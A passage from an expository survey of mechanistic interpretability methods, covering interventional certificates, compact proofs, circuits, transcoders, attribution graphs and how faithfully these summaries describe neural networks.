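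Measuring errors in the output also makes the result independent of the scale of individual units. In many networks, we can multiply a unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any output. This makes the unit's variance a hundred times larger, so a method that keeps the most variable units may then keep different ones. After random rescaling, the units kept by such a method overlapped with its original selection about as much as two random selections would. Asiaee's output-based score gave the same selection every time.

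### Ruling out rival descriptions

A different approach starts from a list of possible descriptions and looks for interventions where they predict different results. Suppose we know that a hidden unit of an adder holds either *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*, with the remaining number in another unit. With (1, 2, 3) as the base, the two candidates predict the same output for the source (4, 5, 6), as the earlier trials on the adders showed, but different outputs for (4, 5, 7). One trial with (4, 5, 7) therefore eliminates one candidate, and we can work out the result of every other swap of that unit from the one that remains.

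Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, develop this idea into an algorithm called Interventional Separation Selection. Each intervention has a cost that grows with its distance from what was observed, and the researcher sets a limit *R*. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Find an intervention of cost at most *R* on which two remaining candidates disagree, by default the cheapest.
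2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.

Testing stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention within the limit *R*. If the true description was on the original list, it is still among them, because it never makes a wrong prediction. In that case, all the remaining candidates predict the correct result for every one of these interventions. This worst-case guarantee requires running only a few of the interventions it covers.

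Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks that take three handwritten digits as input. If the first digit, the pointer, is below 5, the network should select the left digit, and otherwise the right one. It should then output whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour.

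Ordinary accuracy did not distinguish the two. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 such pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but they disagreed with the shape-based answer 26% of the time after a change to the colour or size of one digit. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no amount of purely observational data can remove this uncertainty if the combinations that would tell the two apart never occur.

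For the main experiment, the researchers built networks with one internal unit for each digit, which encodes how large the digit seems. There are infinitely many candidates, differing in how each unit depends on shape and colour, but the researchers could check exactly whether any disagreements of more than 0.05 in the output probability remained. When interventions were limited to a size of 0.5, on a scale where recolouring a digit from pure green to pure red is 1, the algorithm needed an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 allowed interventions per image.

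Khanzadeh and colleagues then checked the certificates by running every allowed intervention. No certificate was wrong in any of the 1,728 runs in which the true description was among the candidates. These included runs with other cost limits and other methods of choosing interventions.

The condition about the candidates is essential. If the unit in our adder example belonged to the decoy adder, the output would stay at 6. That would eliminate both candidates, and the researcher would know something was wrong. A mistake that all the candidates share is more dangerous, because the algorithm tests only points on which they disagree.

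To show this, the researchers built three "bypass" networks. In each, as in the decoy adder, one internal unit holds the expected information about the pointer, but the network uses a separate unit to choose between left and right. Every candidate wrongly implies that overwriting the first unit can change the choice. When the allowed interventions included overwriting that unit and the cost limit was 1, 97% of runs ended with a void certificate (one that is false for some allowed intervention), and nothing in those runs revealed the error.

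A second phase can catch such errors by running random interventions and comparing the results with the survivors' predictions. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of the void certificates. If all the void certificates were equally easy to refute, each check would have had about a 6% chance of refuting a given one, and catching 95% of them would take around 50 checks.

If a void certificate is wrong about a share ρ of interventions, detecting the error with probability 1 − β takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks. An error in 1% of interventions therefore takes about 300 checks to detect with 95% probability. The same arithmetic applies to the 10,000 trials without a failure, so confidence in this worst-case certificate depends on an average-case test of its main assumption.

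The exact version also needs a finite list of allowed interventions and candidates with a fairly simple mathematical form, and the computation it requires can grow exponentially. Khanzadeh and colleagues designed their networks so that each variable had its own unit. If a network instead spreads a variable over many neurons, researchers would first have to find an alignment map, and an error in the map could exclude the true description from the list of candidates.

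### Proofs built from explanations

A proof can guarantee something about every input without running each one, if it uses how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

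Each transformer has a single attention head, which sets how much weight each number in the input receives. A number n gets about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and the head copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any transformer of this type. The second is a record of running that program on the weights of one particular transformer. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

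| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement that tightens the bound | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof works because the output of such a transformer is a weighted mixture. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for the resulting error.

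Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof methods and found that shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. But at a fixed length, the bound was tighter for models in which the simplified account of attention was more accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore present compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound.

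The guarantee holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence, but it still concerns an average over inputs. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% leaves up to 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. The theorem also covers only outputs, not the effects of overwriting an activation.

Small errors are the main obstacle to extending the method. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate, and suggest settling for arguments about typical cases.

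Later work has extended the approach without removing this obstacle. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up on networks that compute group operations (a kind of abstract multiplication) found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. To address the need to write each proof by hand, the 2026 paper derives a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activations of many layers as combinations of one shared set of learned features.

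The proof bounds the crosscoder's reconstruction error layer by layer, and each layer can magnify earlier errors and add its own. Some of the error a layer adds comes from interactions between features, because the simplest approximation keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to about 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The resulting bounds were informative for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

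Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) obtain worst-case guarantees for smaller regions in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour by themselves. They join a network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount. The proof can cover every image within a small distance of chosen examples. It can also cover every set of values that the parts outside the circuit take on such images, which gives a worst-case version of the random replacements in causal scrubbing.

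Circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs often lacked this stability. Hadad and colleagues report that even tiny perturbations could make these circuits disagree with the network. But their proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, and they tested the method on standard vision networks, not language models.

Most transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which limits how far errors can accumulate in such proofs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the fact that after this rescaling, and before the network applies its own scaling factors, none of *d* activations can be further from 0 than √(*d* − 1). For the 768 activations per token in GPT-2 small, that limit is 27.7. Because the limit is the same at every layer, it stops the bound from growing with depth. But it also holds for every possible input,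 so a proof that relies only on this limit uses no information about the particular inputs it was meant to cover.

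## Do circuits, sparse features and attribution graphs meet the standard?

Interpretability researchers usually begin by simplifying the trained network itself, rather than with an algorithm such as "first add *a* and *b*, then add *c*". They cut away components, rewrite activations as combinations of learned features, or draw a graph of which features influence which. Each method produces a coarse-grained model, so we can ask what its variables are, how to read them off the network, and which interventions' effects it should predict.

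| Summary | Coarse-grained variables | State map | Interventions it should predict | What its usual score compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Activations of the components it keeps | Drop everything else | Removing the rest of the network | Outputs before and after the removal |
| Sparse features | Strength of each learned feature | A trained encoder | Raising or lowering a feature | Original and reconstructed activations |
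| Attribution graph | Features active on one prompt | The same encoder | Changing a feature and following the arrows | Influence from features and from error terms |
| Feature label | Whether a concept is present | Whether the feature is active | Adding or removing the concept | The label and the texts that activate the feature |

Only the score for circuits involves an intervention at all.

### Circuits and the choice of ablation

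*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a network's computation that performs a specific task. Its parts may be attention heads, neurons or whole layers. Researchers find circuits by ablation, which means removing a component or overwriting it with an uninformative value. They keep the components whose ablation reduces performance on the task the most. The circuit's faithfulness score is the share of the network's original performance that remains when they ablate everything else.

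This tests one kind of intervention and looks only at the output, so it does not test any claim about what the remaining components compute. The score also depends on how the researchers ablate. Suppose someone claims that the left adder needs only the hidden unit that holds *a* + *b*. The output is off by 4.5 on average if we set the unit for *c* to 0, by 2.5 if we set it to its average value, and by 3.3 if we copy its value from a random input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes of this sort.

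The effect can be large in a language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, of which about 10,000 are in use. They trained a function to predict which pieces matter on each input, and it selects 205 per token on average. They claim that one can remove the other pieces, wholly or partly, in any combination. The last column below gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

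| Treatment of the pieces | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded pieces removed completely | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

(The range in the last row comes from different thresholds for "unneeded".)

Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for the most damaging way to remove the unneeded pieces. After 20 steps of search, the divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8 on the usual form of this measure. So the decomposition does fairly well when pieces are removed at random, but worse than a uniform guess under the most damaging removal found. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches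 would not necessarily be desirable, but the gap shows that average performance is a poor guide to the worst case.

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares two GPT-2 circuits, one for naming the recipient of a gift and one for continuing a sequence. Each was faithful on its own task but scored close to zero on the other (0.14 and −0.15). A circuit found from an equal mixture of prompts scored 0.84 on the first task and 0.46 on the second. A circuit that scores well on mixed prompts may therefore contain two separate mechanisms. The researchers ranked the scores in the same order whether they removed each of GPT-2's 32,491 connections directly or estimated the effects from gradients, though they warn against comparing scores across methods.

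Researchers sometimes interpret circuits that explain only a small part of the behaviour. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one team built circuits with a faithfulness of 0.21 from sparse autoencoder features and then interpreted them.

### What a reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features and rebuilds the activations from them. Its reconstruction error measures how much the state map discards, but not whether the features predict anything about the next layer.

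A transcoder comes closer to a commuting square. It takes the input of an MLP, the block of neurons in each layer of a transformer, and predicts the block's output from a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If the prediction error is low, one step of the square nearly commutes, but only for states the network reaches without intervention.

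The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had an error of 21.7%. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that transcoders typically account for 89% to 95% of the variance in the activations.

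These figures were measured with each layer receiving the original model's activations as input. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model at once, each layer received the errors of the layers before it, and the most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so agreement is probably higher on easier text. Replacing a single layer can also reduce performance substantially. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, with one layer passed through a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, performed only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

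Even a perfect reconstruction can respond wrongly to interventions. Suppose an MLP computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. A transcoder that computes 2*x*₁ makes no errors on that data. But if someone raises *x*₁ alone by 1, the MLP's output rises by 1 and the transcoder's by 2.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured this kind of error in public transcoders by comparing their Jacobians with those of the original MLPs. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that describes how each output responds to a tiny change in each input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement in direction. Almost all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. The comparison covers only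 tiny changes, so the transcoder might match the MLP better or worse under larger interventions.

Reconstruction error does not reliably predict how much a replacement changes the model's outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski built an alternative to the transcoder that keeps only the most active neurons for each token and applies one trained linear map to the result. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than a transcoder did but changed the model's predictions less.

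Many features also depend on the random values from which training starts. In two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in those starting values, about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. Roughly half of those were copies of neurons. Such copies affect the network's output. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the features that match a known group of arithmetic neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

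### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a summary of how a model produces one token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in several steps:

1. Replace every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction.
2. At each layer, add an error term equal to whatever the reconstruction missed on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between words, and the factors that rescale activations.
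4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to each later feature it affects. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output.

Before the last step, the model gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence for the graph. Suppose a layer computes 3*x* and its transcoder computes 2*x*. On a prompt where *x* = 4, the layer outputs 12 and the transcoder 8, so the error term is 4. The corrected replacement computes 2*x* + 4, which matches the layer at *x* = 4. If we set *x* to 0, the layer outputs 0 but the replacement outputs 4.

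The usual scores measure how much of the graph's influence comes from error terms. The replacement score counts only influence that traces back to the prompt entirely through features, while the completeness score gives partial credit for inputs that come from features. On one example prompt, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

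Completeness can stay high when the features no longer fit the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact in a model's weights and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by only 0.06, because the error terms absorbed what the transcoder now missed.

Pruning adds a further trade-off, between a graph's size and its completeness. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, the default setting gave 55 nodes and 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes had 0.58.

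All these scores come from the replacement model. Testing the graph as a causal claim requires changing features in the original network. Ameisen and colleagues did this for every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation averaged 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs find important connections, although the comparison ignored the sign of each effect and attention stayed frozen. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that experiments with frozen attention are nearly certain to confirm a direct arrow, so the informative cases are effects that pass through several features. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable agreement from a related test on an image generator.

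Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 predicted which part of the answer would change when features were suppressed, but not what it would become. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed, as the graph implies. Adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't explain both results. It fits the 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but when the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

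One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). The discrepancies became much larger over the following layers, especially in the size of the changes. In the 3*x* example, five such layers in a row would multiply a change by 243 in the network and by 32 in the replacement. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately, but their responses to interventions were no more faithful and perhaps slightly less so.

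Some mechanisms are missing from attribution graphs. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the attention pattern is frozen.

Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. In one case, graphs from single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph merged the repetition into features in layer 1. If the original model contains that chain, an intervention halfway along it has no counterpart in the cross-layer graph.

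### Error terms and discarded atoms

An error term resembles the noise in the Mori–Zwanzig equation. Both are the difference between what the full system does and what the retained variables account for, and adding either back makes the simplified description exact.

However, the Mori–Zwanzig equation also has a memory term for the part of the discarded variables' effect that depends on the retained variables' earlier values. An error term in an attribution graph has no incoming arrows, so it stays fixed when earlier features change. In the 3*x* example, the missing part is *x*, but the graph contains only the number 4. This is like recording the noise in one atomistic simulation and replaying it unchanged in another where the beads have been moved.

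The leftover force and a transcoder's error also differ statistically. The mean force is an average over a fibre, so at equilibrium the leftover force averages to zero for every arrangement of the beads. A transcoder's errors can lean consistently in one direction, because its training also penalises active features. At equilibrium, the size and duration of the noise also determine the memory, so a modeller can estimate one from the other. The size of a transcoder's error can't be used to estimate how the error would respond to an intervention, since a small error might change sharply when the features change and a large one might not change at all.

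### Labels

To read an attribution graph, people need to know what its features represent. Researchers, or language models they use, usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In one common test, a judge sees several of these texts along with one that does not activate the feature, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't belong. This tests whether the texts have something in common, not whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the label implies.

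Ameisen and colleagues were able to check their labels for arithmetic features against every possible case, which is rarely possible, and found numerous mistakes. For instance, they had labeled a feature "sums ending in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 37 + 58. They expect labels to be harder to get right in vaguer areas, such as refusals.

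A label may also fit only a feature's strongest activations. One feature that the researchers grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". In tests by Shabalin and Piotrowski, individual neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged only on their strongest activations, but less interpretable when judged on the full range. The transcoders were clearly better for rare and specific concepts. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase about three quarters of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never did.

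Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". They therefore combine similar features by hand into groups called supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, and they can be grouped because only the initial D matters. The grouping is sound on this prompt for the same reason that a Markov chain is lumpable when all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. On another prompt, the differences between the three features might affect the answer.

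### Which assumptions do papers state?

Drawing a causal claim from any of these scores requires assumptions. For example, someone who patches activations has to assume that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, as it does in the example by Makelov and colleagues. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state such assumptions. They argue that interpretability papers should list the conditions under which their data support a causal conclusion, as is customary in econometrics.

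None of the first ten papers examined had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers presented a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three did so partly. The other two kept the score and the assumptions separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders judged that 19 to 26 made this substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic information about each paper. The ten-paper audit gives stronger evidence on that point, though it had only one coder and its sample was not random.

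The unstated assumption that a sparse autoencoder recovers a network's one true set of features may be false. If it were true, a larger autoencoder should not find a very different set, but Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one.

Definitions of faithfulness also differ in strictness. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, an interpretation is η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η on every input in the task. The definition separately requires the interpretation to be an abstraction of the circuit, but η measures only the difference in outputs. "First add *a* and *b*" matches the right adder with η = 0. Reporting only that number would be a much weaker claim than saying that the interpretation is a causal abstraction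 of the circuit.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection to judging transcoders by their outputs, since two different mechanisms that always give the same outputs would count as equally faithful. It treats interventions on the original model as a more independent check, because if the transcoder misrepresents the computation, the effects it predicts will tend not to appear.

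*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance, and an explanation must predict the effect of each intervention within that tolerance. The model must also have encountered, in training, the kinds of altered states that these interventions produce. This condition avoids judging a network by its behaviour in states it was not trained to handle, but it excludes most existing networks.

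### Useful without being faithful

Many researchers do not need a summary that meets the full condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from an ambitious kind that aims at complete understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on other tasks as a virtue of an explanation, and mention work that used sparse autoencoder features to remove knowledge from models and build more robust classifiers.

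Debugging is the clearest case. If suppressing a suspicious feature found in a graph removes the fault from the original model, on new prompts too, the repair works even if the graph is wrong elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs mainly as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues used their decomposition to edit by hand the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they expected. Lin and Liu accept that engineers can work like this without listing assumptions, as long as they don't describe their results in causal language.

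The pragmatic argument is weaker for unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the letters in the request. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.
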